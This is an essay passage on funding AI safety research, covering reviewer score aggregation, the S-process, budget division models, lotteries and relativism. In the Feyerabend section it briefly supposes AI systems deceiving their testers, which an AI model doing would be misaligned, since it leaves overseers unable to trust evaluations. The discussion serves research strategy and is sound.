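### When reviewers combine the marks in their heads

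Most reviewers work without a table of scores under different models. They mark a proposal on several criteria, then decide on an overall score without having to show how they combined the marks. In 2015 the philosopher Carole Lee identified this step as a source of bias in peer review, which she called *commensuration bias*. Reviewers have to turn different kinds of strengths and weaknesses into a single measure of merit, and they can distort what gets published or funded if they systematically prioritise some criteria over others.

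At the US National Institutes of Health, for example, the score for a project's "approach", which mainly concerns its methods, has predicted the overall score better than the score for innovation has. This could make funding more cautious than an agency intends when it asks for innovative work. It can happen even if reviewers treat every applicant fairly and agree with one another perfectly. The bias comes from how they all weight the criteria, so adding more reviewers who weight them the same way won't remove it. Lee looked for remedies in how journals and funders organise review.

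The same could easily happen with AI safety proposals. In the earlier example based on AISI's criteria, the theorem won if innovation counted double, and the hacking test won if feasibility did. If most reviewers give feasibility double weight without saying so, theoretical proposals will tend to lose round after round, even though nobody decided that they should. Some reviewers may do this because they expect dangerous systems soon, and others because a timetable is easier to judge than a new idea. The funder would want to keep the first influence and remove the second, but it can't separate them in an overall score.

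Ritesh Noothigattu, Nihar Shah and Ariel Procaccia proposed a way to make the weights consistent in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2021). Their method uses existing reviews to learn a single function that represents how the community as a whole turns marks on each criterion into an overall score. Better marks must never lower the predicted score. Among the functions that meet this condition, the method chooses the one with the smallest total gap between the predicted scores and those the reviewers gave. The organisers can then apply this function to every submission.

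The best prediction depends on how the computer measures the gaps. Suppose three reviewers give identical marks on the criteria but overall scores of 3, 7 and 8. If the computer adds up the plain differences, the best prediction is 7, the middle score. If it squares them first, the best prediction is 6, the average. If the third reviewer exaggerates and gives a 10 instead of an 8, the middle score stays the same but the average rises. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, within the family of measures they studied, only the sum of plain differences meets three conditions. Roughly, the method must follow unanimous verdicts, must not put a clearly worse paper above a better one, and must not let reviewers gain by misreporting their opinions.

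The method was tried on reviews from the 2017 IJCAI, a large AI conference. Technical quality and significance had a strong and fairly steady influence on the reviewers' verdicts. Writing and relevance mattered mainly when they were very good or very bad, so a simple set of weights would have misdescribed how reviewers used them.

Such a function would protect applicants from a reviewer with unusual weights, but it would also reproduce any bias that most reviewers share, which was Lee's main concern. Using one is even riskier in a field that disagrees about its central problem. If 70 of 80 reviewers expect early failures, the function will mostly reflect what matters under that model, and the other ten reviewers' judgements will be lost as noise. A funder that wants to keep those judgements should ask reviewers separately how useful the work would be under each model and how likely they think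 each model is to be right.

### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund deals with disagreement by letting its reviewers, whom it calls recommenders, direct money according to their own judgement. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn developed the procedure with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for "simulation", because an app simulates what would happen to the money under different choices. The process runs roughly as follows:

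1. Organisations apply, and may receive a "speculation grant" while they wait. Approval for one guarantees that their application is eligible for the full round.
2. The funder agrees on a group of recommenders, who read the applications.
3. For each application, every recommender draws a curve showing the value of one more dollar at each level of funding. In earlier rounds they set three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which money would be useless, and the shape of the decline in between.
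4. The recommenders discuss the applications over several meetings and revise their curves.
5. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing the value of letting that person direct one more dollar.
6. The app allocates the money in small steps. In earlier rounds, recommenders took simulated turns to give $1,000 to whichever application they valued most at that point, allowing for what it had already received.
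7. The funder makes final adjustments and decides whether to follow the recommendations.

Suppose three recommenders apply this method to the four proposals from the example. Each believes a different model and has $100,000 to direct. The marks in the table are the values they place on the first dollar given to each proposal, and each value falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. The recommenders each give their full $100,000 to one proposal: the one who believes in early failures funds evaluations, the one who believes in hidden failures funds interpretability, and the one who believes in new architecture funds theory. There is no cycle because the method doesn't need a group ranking. The recommenders also don't need a common scale. Multiplying all of one recommender's values by 1.5 wouldn't change the result, since where each person's money goes depends only on that person's own comparisons.

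With a little more money, the recommender who believes in early failures would rightly start to fund the benchmark, even though interpretability dominates it. After $100,000, the next dollar for interpretability is worth only 2.5 to this recommender, while the first dollar for the benchmark is worth 4. A ranking of whole proposals would not show this.

Seemingly small details can matter when a budget is divided according to several assessors' preferences. *Musing about preference allocation* (Carlson, 2023) describes two assessors who both want the first $50 to go to one charity and the next $50 to another. If each gets part of a $100 budget and ignores what the other has spent, their favourite charity receives more than $50, although both wanted an even split. To avoid this, the allocation has to apply their preferences to the combined spending.

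Suppose one assessor wants to split $100 between two charities as $25 and $75, and another wants $30 and $70. The person in charge trusts the first assessor more, so a weighted average would give the first charity $26.50. But if the money goes out in stages, the less trusted assessor can top up the first charity from $25 to $30, and the more trusted one can't take anything back. Carlson shows that someone with a small share of the budget can decide the outcome completely in this way.

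### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, six in the Main Track and three in each of two smaller tracks, for work on fairness and freedom, that the fund had added in 2024. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations worth $34.33 million, well above the original estimate of $10–20 million. About $29 million went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

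A simulated participant called the Synthetic Mean Recommender also allocated money. The app built it by averaging all the recommenders' curves, after weighting them to give each person equal influence. A selection of the results shows where the money came from, in thousands of dollars:

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (evaluations) | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 | 548 |
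| Timaeus (interpretability) | 80 | 195 | 0 | 1 | 276 |
| CORAL (Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory) | 47 | 71 | 0 | 22 | 140 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (warnings about superintelligence) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| FAR AI (technical safety research) | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Ovelle Bio (fertility technology) | 559 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 667 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", so an unusual agenda can get funding if a single recommender holds the model that makes it look valuable. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got 97 per cent of its recommendation from the three people in the Freedom Track. It might have received very little under a procedure based on average scores.

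FAR AI's result suggests that when everyone spends on their favourites, an organisation that many people like but few put first may do poorly. Nearly three quarters of FAR AI's recommended funding came from the synthetic mean, which directed only about a tenth of the money overall. However, the averaging brings back the problem of scale that the rest of the process avoids, because giving people "equal influence" means choosing how to compare one person's curves with another's.

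Because the recommenders drew whole curves, the fund could also estimate how it would have distributed a larger budget. With another $15 million, METR would have received a further $1.21 million and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a further $160,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). In the actual round, the institute had received about three times as much as METR, so a new donor who gave in proportion to the original grants would have misjudged where the recommenders thought more money was needed.

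Disagreement about the models remains, and part of it now appears in the funder's curves for the recommenders. On average, each Freedom Track recommender directed about $4.7 million, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track. If recommenders hold different models, these shares work much like credences in the models. But they also reflect how much the funder trusts each recommender's competence and shares their aims. The announcement does not break down the reasons for these amounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether a neglected agenda needs better evidence or an advocate the funder trusts more.

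Each recommender's own curve also hides the reasons behind it. A low value for theory might mean that the recommender thinks dangerous systems will arrive too soon for it to help, doubts the team, or expects someone else to fund the work. Recommenders can also act tactically, leaving a popular organisation to the others and saving money for a personal favourite. Because the curves depend partly on how much an organisation could usefully spend, applicants have a reason to ask for more than they need. In 2025 applicants could also improve their evaluations by taking some of the money as a matching pledge, which pays out only if they raise money elsewhere, so the process rewarded confidence in fundraising as well as good research.

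The most serious difficulty concerns projects that might do harm. When funding depends on individual recommenders' enthusiasm, a recommender who considers a project dangerous can withhold support but can't cancel out someone else's. At least two recommenders publicly disowned the grant to Ovelle Bio, which still received a recommendation of $667,000. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*: when any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to the most optimistic member, who may be mistaken. If each of 12 recommenders had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a harmful project, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would favour it would be 46 per cent. Discussion between the recommenders should reduce this risk, and the funder can always refuse to pay.

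The Survival and Flourishing Fund is using the process again in 2026. It estimated that it would distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds and tracks, and planned to announce recommendations throughout the autumn. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* put $10–20 million of this in the Main Track, again with six recommenders, and expected the Main Round's results in September. The fund could make later rounds easier to interpret by asking recommenders which model of the problem they had assumed for their largest and smallest values, and how likely they thought that model was. It could also let them enter negative values for projects they consider harmful, though it would then have to decide how much one recommender's negative value should count against another's positive value.

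## Dividing a budget instead of naming a winner

A funder that has decided which agenda is best may still do better to give part of its money to the second best. A ranking is enough to place a single grant, but each further grant to the same agenda usually adds less than the one before, because the strongest teams and most obvious experiments get money first. ARIA's directors choose projects as a set partly for this reason, and recommenders in the S-process draw curves showing how much further funding would add instead of writing lists.

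Suppose a funder has four units of money for two agendas and wants at least one to succeed. With *m* units, agenda A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ᵐ) and agenda B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ᵐ). A's chance of success approaches 0.6 as its funding grows, and each unit halves the remaining gap. B's chance approaches 0.3 in the same way, so A is twice as likely to succeed as B when both get the same funding.

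| Units to A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one, if independent | At least one, if the models are rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.525 | 0.150 | **0.596** | **0.675** |
| 2 and 2 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.574 | **0.675** |
| 1 and 3 | 0.300 | 0.263 | 0.484 | 0.563 |

Giving everything to A is never the best choice here, because the fourth unit would raise A's chance by less than 0.04, while spending it on B would raise B's chance from 0 to 0.15.

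The last two columns differ because of the cases in which both agendas succeed. If the successes are independent, this happens with probability 0.45 × 0.225, or about 0.10, under an even split. The second success then adds nothing, since the funder needed only one. If A and B rest on rival models of the problem that cannot both be true, they never both succeed, and the funder can add the two probabilities. Moving the third unit from A to B then lowers A's chance of success by 0.075 and raises B's by the same amount, so 3:1 and 2:2 tie. With independent successes, part of B's gain falls in cases where A also succeeds, so 3:1 is better. Disagreement about the nature of the danger is therefore a reason to spread money more evenly.

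### Kitcher's chemists

The general argument comes from the philosophy of science. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined that on an April morning in 1787 the evidence favoured the phlogiston theory over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all soon change sides. A ruler in charge of the chemists would prefer to have some working on each theory. Kitcher's real example was continental drift, which seemed physically impossible in the 1920s and 1930s. A few geologists kept working on it anyway, and he thought the science was better off for it even if the choice was unreasonable for them individually.

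To find the best division, Kitcher considered two methods for solving one problem. A method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − exp(−*kn*)), where *p* is its ceiling and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra effort. If there are *N* workers and the methods cannot both succeed, the number who should use the more promising method is

(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*

The four-unit example has this form, with *k* equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives A 2.5 units, halfway between the two splits that tied. If the funder could divide its money into any amounts, B should get a share unless A's ceiling were at least 16 times B's.

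Kitcher then asked how scientists could reach a good division without anyone assigning them to methods, and found that ambition might be enough. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Some scientists will then leave a crowded method for a less promising one with fewer competitors. With 90 scientists, ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, and *k* at 0.1, they settle at roughly 60 and 30. Their chance of solving the problem is then about 0.88, close to the best possible 0.89 and far above the 0.60 they would have if they all chose the better method.

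Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if a rival was only days behind. Strevens explains this custom, the priority rule, as a way of allocating effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little, and giving almost no credit for it discourages scientists from duplicating each other's work. But Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, points out that this defence assumes findings are replicable, and argues that the rule systematically discourages scientists from checking whether they are. This is a particular concern for funders of AI safety research, because a company might release a dangerous system after relying on one team's unchecked result.

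The invisible hand is also weaker in AI safety than in Kitcher's story, because there is no agreed discovery that would win the prize and researchers cannot easily change methods. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science help determine how researchers divide themselves up. Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the philanthropic money in AI safety that it is something like Kitcher's ruler, although no funder has the "unerring eye" for the merits of theories that Kitcher gave his ruler.

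### How long to keep both

A division that is sensible now may not stay sensible. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, studied how long a scientific community should keep working on competing ideas. He used the history of stomach ulcer research as an example. Some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but a 1954 study found none in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers turned to stomach acid as the explanation. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial theory in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

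In Zollman's model, scientists repeatedly choose whichever of two methods looks better to them, observe how well it works, and share the result with their contacts. If the better method has an unlucky start and everyone hears about it at once, they may all abandon it, and nobody will then collect the results that would have shown it was better. Zollman found two ways to keep both methods in use long enough to prevent this. Scientists can hear about fewer of their colleagues' results, or they can start with such strong opinions that a few bad results don't change their minds. If both conditions hold, the disagreement never ends, and the community fails to settle on the better method even when the evidence is plentiful.

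AI safety may be at risk of that last outcome, since its schools hold strong prior views and some read mainly their own members' work. Restricting communication would be a poor remedy for premature agreement in any case, because later simulations showed that its benefits depend heavily on the details of the model. A funder can protect a minority agenda more directly by promising it money for a fixed period, such as three years, and deciding in advance what it will look at before renewing the grant.

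### Followers, mavericks and a misplaced sign

In Kitcher's model, scientists know how promising each method is. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, studied scientists who have to find this out. They simulated a landscape of 10,201 squares, each representing one approach to a topic, including its questions, instruments and background theory. A square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn from that approach. The landscape is mostly flat, with two hills.

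The simulated scientists start on the flat land and can see only their immediate surroundings. "Controls" ignore one another and move uphill when they can. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid them. In the published results, the mavericks did far better than the other two groups. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to 400 followers, the share of the hills explored rose from 17 to 28 per cent. (They called this a 165 per cent increase, but it is 65 per cent.) They concluded that the mavericks had stimulated the followers, and that the ideal community would probably contain many followers and a few mavericks, assuming mavericks cost more.

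This would be a convenient finding for anyone who wants to fund eccentric research, but much of it came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code. On flat land, the controls stood still 98 per cent of the time instead of walking on. The followers' rule contained "greater than or equal to" where it should have had "greater than", so a lone follower on flat land stepped back and forth between two squares for ever. Corrected versions gave very different results for groups of ten:

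| Ten scientists | Found both peaks, as published | Found both peaks, rerun | Average steps, as published | Average steps, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% | 6,075 | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | 79% | none | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% | 80 | 121 |

The mavericks also no longer stimulated the followers to explore more. A hundred followers explored 23 per cent of the hills without mavericks and 21 per cent when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group explored more in total only because of the mavericks' own exploration. Alexander and colleagues also devised a "swarm", whose members all follow the same rule and keep some distance from their neighbours. The median time to find both peaks was 37 steps for swarms of 100 and 54 for groups of 100 mavericks.

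Alexander and colleagues' distinction between coordination and cognitive diversity is more useful to funders than either set of results. *Coordination* means that people work on different projects, while *cognitive diversity* means that they choose projects in different ways. The swarm is well coordinated but has no cognitive diversity. Kitcher's argument and the four-unit example support coordination, and the criticism does not affect them. A funder whose staff all think alike can still fund several agendas, although the staff may all overlook the same one.

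Alexander and colleagues also tried landscapes on which the value of one choice depends on many others. Copying a colleague's successful change led to much faster progress where similar approaches had similar values, but didn't help where their values were unrelated. Nobody knows which kind of landscape AI safety is, so a funder cannot use a simulation to decide what proportion of mavericks to support. However, Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, built a different model with "explorers" and "extractors", and found that the two types do help each other if scientists can move far enough from their present work and know enough about what others are doing.

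### Shimi's case for pluralism

Adam Shimi uses the history of science, rather than simulations, to argue for pluralism in alignment research. He distinguishes four forms it could take. A single researcher can use several methods. A field can pursue several approaches to one precisely stated problem, state the problem in several precise ways (which Shimi calls operationalisations), or work on several different problems.

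His example of many approaches comes from the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of electrolysis. In 1800, chemists found that passing an electric current through water produced hydrogen at one wire and oxygen at the other. They were puzzled that the two gases appeared inches apart if the current was splitting water molecules. Some proposed that electricity carried one of the gases invisibly through the water, and others that molecules exchanged atoms in a chain all the way across. No account was satisfactory, and chemists used several for decades. Svante Arrhenius's eventual theory of ions combined ideas from three of the competing systems, so settling early on any one of them might have delayed it.

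Shimi illustrates operationalisations with the history of atomic weights. Chemists could measure that water contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, but they needed water's formula to infer the weights of the atoms, and the weights to infer the formula. Different groups defined atoms through weights, volumes of gas, electrical behaviour or the substitutions a compound allowed. Each group learned things the others could not, and by the 1860s chemists had combined most of the systems into the formulas now in use. In alignment, assuming that advanced AI will resemble today's machine learning systems is one operationalisation, and assuming that it will resemble the brain is another.

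Shimi expects the greatest benefits from having several approaches and several operationalisations. He is much more doubtful about working on several problems, because researchers will drift towards the easier ones, and solving an easier problem may not prevent the disaster. As a counterexample to pluralism in general, he cites linguists, who have reconstructed much of the ancestor of the Indo-European languages with essentially one method. He explains that pluralism helps when the evidence is scattered and is less necessary when one method keeps yielding more.

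The historical cases offer some support for pluralism, but Shimi picked them because pluralism worked, and he sets aside the questions of money and psychology that a funder has to face. Chemists could also wait sixty years for the right formula, and AI safety researchers may not have that long. His warning about easier problems is sound but hard to apply, because people with different models disagree about which problem is the real one.

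### Open Philanthropy's worldviews

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has applied a similar idea to its whole budget. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) starts from comparisons that depend on very debatable questions, such as whether a chicken matters almost as much as a person, 1–10 per cent as much, or not at all. A donor who settled on one answer might give all their money to helping farm animals, or none of it. Karnofsky proposed instead putting substantial resources behind each worldview that seemed plausible enough. A worldview is a set of beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving and that people may never be able to evaluate conclusively.

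Two of Karnofsky's main reasons for dividing a budget among worldviews were deep uncertainty about which one is right and diminishing returns within each. He didn't rely on an investor's reason for diversifying, which is to avoid ruin, because a foundation isn't ruined when a grant fails. He also argued from fairness that people with different worldviews might agree to share the money if they had to settle on a policy before knowing which of them would control it. The practical benefits he added include gaining experience in several fields, which lets a foundation move money later if it changes its mind, and appealing to a wider range of donors.

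In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) considered how to size each share. A funder could divide its capital into "buckets" according to its credence in each worldview. It could also weigh how much is at stake if each worldview is right, which would give a great deal to worldviews concerned with the very long future. Or it could divide the capital as the worldviews would have agreed to if they had bargained with one another.

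Fixed shares can be wasteful by everyone's standards, as Nuño Sempere described in 2023. Suppose a funder gives the same amount every year to preventing misuse and to preventing loss of control. This year, the last $1 million spent on misuse achieves 4 units of value by the standards of people worried about misuse, while the last $1 million spent on loss of control achieves 1 unit by the standards of people worried about loss of control. Next year the figures are reversed. If the funder moved $1 million to misuse this year and moved it back next year, each side would lose 1 unit and gain 4. Sempere noted that finding such trades requires the difficult comparisons that fixed shares were meant to avoid.

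The shares also depend on how someone draws the boundaries between models. If three models get equal shares and an advocate splits one of them into two versions, that model's share grows from a third to a half. Weighting by credence prevents this, but the funder then needs credences it can defend. If the funder weights by the stakes, an advocate can claim almost the whole budget for a worldview by asserting that its stakes are enormous.

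A funder doesn't need the fairness argument for most choices between AI safety agendas, because the disputes are about facts and the funder can estimate what the next dollar would add, as in the four-unit example. Bargains between worldviews become useful when people disagree about values.

### Drawing lots among the proposals nobody can separate

Within an agenda, a funder often receives more good proposals than it can fund, and reviewers' scores rank the good ones poorly. Several funders have responded with partial lotteries, in which reviewers first reject the weak proposals and then some or all of the rest enter a random draw.

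The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000 each. A panel decides only whether a proposal is workable and could transform its field, and those that pass go into the draw. Liu and colleagues surveyed the applicants and reported in 2020 that 63 per cent of those who replied found a lottery acceptable for these grants, but only 40 per cent did for other kinds. Applicants who had won a grant liked the lottery more than those who had not. In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany began trying a mixed version, in which a jury chose its favourites and then drew lots among the other proposals it considered good enough.

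The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a lottery only for borderline proposals. In a method that Heyard and colleagues published in 2022, statisticians use the reviewers' scores to estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. If the whole range lies above the funding line, the foundation funds the proposal. If the range crosses the line, the proposal can go into a draw. More proposals are decided by chance when reviewers disagree more. The British Academy began a lottery trial in 2022 with grants of up to £10,000 and reported early on that the awards were going to a wider mix of people and institutions.

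These trials show that lotteries are practical and that many researchers will accept them. They haven't shown that lotteries produce better research or save applicants much time, since people still have to write a proposal good enough to enter. The best argument for lotteries is honesty, because if a second panel would have chosen differently, a draw gives equally good applicants equal chances without implying that the losers' work was worse.

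Before a draw, AI safety funders would need to remove proposals that might do serious harm, because a reckless project would otherwise have the same odds as a careful one. They would also need to check whether the proposals depend on the same assumptions. Suppose ten proposals are tied for four grants, and six of them depend on present AI architectures lasting. A simple draw has about a 45 per cent chance of giving at least three of the grants to those six. The funder can avoid this by holding separate draws for groups of proposals that depend on different assumptions.

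### When concentration is better

Contrary to the assumption so far, the first unit of money doesn't do the most good in work that needs a minimum size. Kitcher therefore also considered returns that start slowly, speed up once a team reaches a critical size and then level off. If a method receives a share *x* of the resources it needs, its chance of success is *p*(3*x*² − 2*x*³), and money beyond *x* = 1 adds nothing.

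With the same ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 and the same rival models, the best division now depends on how much each agenda needs. If two units are enough for each, an even split reaches both ceilings and gives a total chance of 0.9. If each needs four, giving everything to A gives 0.6, a 3:1 split gives 0.55 and an even split gives only 0.45. A funder that gives twenty agendas a little each may leave all of them too small to succeed. Kitcher noticed that a community can also get stuck on one method because one researcher switching alone can't make the alternative viable. He suggested that a laboratory director could solve this by moving a whole group at once. A funder can do the same by paying for a complete team at the start.

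A funder also has reason to concentrate its budget when agendas are likely to fail together. Suppose that in the original example, where each unit of funding closes half the remaining gap between an agenda's chance of success and its ceiling, A and B both depend on one assumption that has a 60 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, enough money would make A certain to succeed and give B an even chance. If it is false, both fail. Each agenda's own chance of success is the same as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.563 with everything on A, 0.544 with a 3:1 split and 0.506 with an even split. B no longer offers any protection if A's assumption is false, so the funder should put the whole budget into A, the better agenda. It could then look for a third agenda that doesn't need the assumption.

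The remaining argument for concentration is that time may be short. A funder with three years cannot wait for competing schools to combine their ideas, and slow research may finish too late. The strength of this argument depends on when general AI will arrive, and forecasts differ by decades. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 as its users' median date for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute asked about systems better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

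A rough calculation illustrates how the difference between the forecasts affects priorities. Suppose that dangerous systems have the same chance of arriving each year, provided they haven't arrived already, and that the median wait is 6 years on the early forecast and 24 on the late one. Also suppose that a capability test takes 2 years to develop, a theorem that engineers can use takes 12, and the theorem is three times as valuable as the test if both are ready in time.

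| Forecast | Test ready in time | Theorem ready in time | Value of test | Value of theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait of 6 years | 79% | 25% | **0.79** | 0.75 |
| Median wait of 24 years | 94% | 71% | 0.94 | **2.12** |
| Equal credence in both | 87% | 48% | 0.87 | **1.44** |

The test's value hardly changes between forecasts, but the theorem is worth almost three times as much on the late forecast as on the early one, which reverses their order. The last row shows the risk of planning around a single date. For someone with equal credence in both forecasts, the theorem is the better investment because it does so much good when there is time to complete it. But that person might reject it because it would take 12 years and their median wait is about 11.

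The dates in such a calculation are more uncertain than they look. Dangerous systems could arrive before anything that forecasters would call general AI, which would favour the test. AI systems may also do part of the mathematical work, so that the theorem is proved years earlier. A funder that expects either could delay some slow research, since researchers in a later, larger field will know better which theorems they need. But someone has to train the mathematicians in the meantime, and a research group that closes for lack of money in 2027 will not be available in 2035.

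## When plural standards become relativism

A funder that backs several agendas and asks each for a different kind of evidence can still judge them, though it may seem to have given up doing so. *Pluralism* is the view that people should keep several approaches or models in use, each open to criticism. *Relativism* is the view that a judgement is right or wrong only relative to a set of standards, and that no set is better than another. A pluralist funder can turn down a proposal because it is bad, whereas a relativist funder can say only that the proposal is bad by its own standards, which the applicants may not share.

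### What a ranking can depend on

People who call a ranking of proposals "relative" may mean that it depends on a purpose, as it does under Parker's standard of adequacy for purpose. That dependence does not make the ranking relativist, because people with different aims can still agree on which proposal best serves a given purpose, just as they can agree that a spade is better than a fork for digging a trench.

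They may also mean that the ranking depends on credences. In the invented example of four proposals, interpretability ranked above evaluations for anyone who put the chance of hidden failures above about 27 per cent. Reviewers on either side of that figure will rank the proposals differently, but each can see how the other's ranking follows from the other's estimate. They disagree about a fact, and evidence may eventually show whose estimate was nearer the truth.

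The claim that a ranking of research agendas depends on standards is relativist only if it means that the standards belong to a research community and nobody outside that community is in a position to criticise them. On this view, theorists and testers each judge their own work by their own standards, and when they disagree there is nothing for either group to be wrong about.

A sociologist can report that the two groups use different standards without being a relativist, because one group's standards may be worse. Philosophers call such a report *descriptive relativism*. Someone can also be a relativist about values but not about evidence. They might hold that neither preventing extinction nor preventing terrorist attacks is objectively more important, but that there is a fact about which proposals would prevent either.

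A team answering its critics can easily slide from saying that it has a different purpose to saying that it has different expectations about AI. When the critics ask for the evidence behind those expectations, the team may reply that no outsider could understand it. This last reply is the only one that puts the team's work beyond criticism.

### "Anything goes"

Paul Feyerabend made the slogan "anything goes" famous in *Against Method* (1975). He argued that scientists had broken every plausible rule of method at some time, and that science had gained from it. Galileo defended a moving earth although a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, which most people took as proof that the earth stands still. He also relied on a telescope that worked well for distant ships but gave poor and sometimes contradictory images of the sky. A rule against theories that conflict with observation would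 have stopped him. Feyerabend thought that if people insist on a rule without exceptions, the only one left is "anything goes". He later explained that the phrase was what a horrified rationalist would say after looking closely at history, not his own principle.

Feyerabend also had a practical reason for keeping rival theories alive. Some evidence against a theory can be found only with the help of another. Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of particles suspended in water, conflicts with the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, but physicists could show this only after using the rival kinetic theory to work out what to measure. Similarly, a funder that paid only for behavioural tests might never learn that systems were deceiving the testers, because interpretability researchers are the most likely to find out.

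In a 1964 essay, Feyerabend distinguished the crank from the respectable thinker, who may start from the same idea. The crank keeps defending the idea in its original form, while the respectable thinker works out its details, learns the objections and tries it on cases that seem to favour the other side. A funder can observe this difference without knowing whether the idea is true. Feyerabend came much closer to relativism in *Science in a Free Society* (1978), where he wanted all traditions to have equal rights and equal access to power. He moved away from relativism in his last years because he had come to think that cultures are not closed and can learn from one another.

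Kuhn answered the charge of relativism in a 1969 postscript for the second edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He imagined the theories of a science as branches of an evolutionary tree. He thought a neutral observer could usually tell an early theory from a later one by how accurately it predicted and how many problems it had solved. Kuhn therefore called himself a believer in scientific progress, but he refused to say that later theories come closer to the truth about what nature is made of.

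His answer helps AI safety less than it helps physics, because it suits sciences whose members agree on what the problems are. But a reviewer can apply a smaller version to a single agenda by asking whether its researchers can now predict or prove things that, by their own account, they could not three years ago. If an agenda has not improved even by its researchers' own standards, they cannot defend it by pointing out that other people's standards differ.

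### Boghossian's case against relativism and Kusch's defence

In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Paul Boghossian set out relativism about evidence as three claims. The first is that there are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of evidence justifies. The second is that when people say evidence justifies a belief, we should therefore take them to mean that it does so according to the system of rules they accept. The third is that there are many fundamentally different systems, and no facts make one more correct than another.

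One of Boghossian's examples is Cardinal Bellarmine, who opposed Galileo and is supposed to have trusted scripture over the telescope on questions about the heavens. The philosopher Richard Rorty had suggested that no neutral standard could show Bellarmine was wrong to do so. Boghossian replied that Bellarmine's system was not fundamentally different from Galileo's. Bellarmine relied on his eyes and on ordinary inference for nearly everything, including reading the Bible, so he needed a reason to treat the sky as an exception.

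Reviewers can also challenge a school of AI safety researchers that demands replication of every rival experiment but trusts its own intuitions about superintelligence. The school may have a good reason for the exception, since nobody can experiment on systems that do not exist. But it still has to give that reason, and others can then ask whether intuitions about unbuilt technology have been reliable in the past.

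Boghossian also thought that relativism undermines itself. A system of rules consists of general statements about what justifies what. If every particular statement of this kind is false unless someone adds "according to my system", the general statements in the system must be false or incomplete too, and it is hard to see why anyone should follow them.

Martin Kusch, who has defended relativism in works including *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science* (2020), thinks critics often attack a position few relativists hold. Relativists deny that there is a neutral ranking of systems. This doesn't commit them to saying that all systems are equally good, because that would itself be a neutral ranking. They can still criticise other systems by the standards of their own, as everyone else does.

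This correction is fair, and it makes relativism less alarming but also less useful to an applicant who wants to escape criticism. If Kusch is right, a funder may reject a proposal by its own standards without needing neutral ones. And if those standards include taking account of other people's evidence, as most funders would say theirs do, the funder can't dismiss an objection just because it comes from an outsider. The funder can leave the philosophical question open, but it does need to know whether anyone is treating a set of standards as beyond criticism.

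The two sides interpret the history of continental drift differently. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists accepted this only in the 1960s, after magnetic surveys of the sea floor. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, doubts the usual story that irrefutable evidence produced a consensus, and discusses the view of some sociologists that evidence is always ambiguous and that experts end a controversy partly by agreement among themselves. Erik Weber and Dunja Šešelja defended rationalist accounts of the debate in a 2020 response, and Pellegrini has since replied. Even if experts do end controversies by agreement, some agreements are better justified than others, and geologists who accepted drift after the magnetic surveys had more evidence than those who dismissed Wegener in the 1920s.

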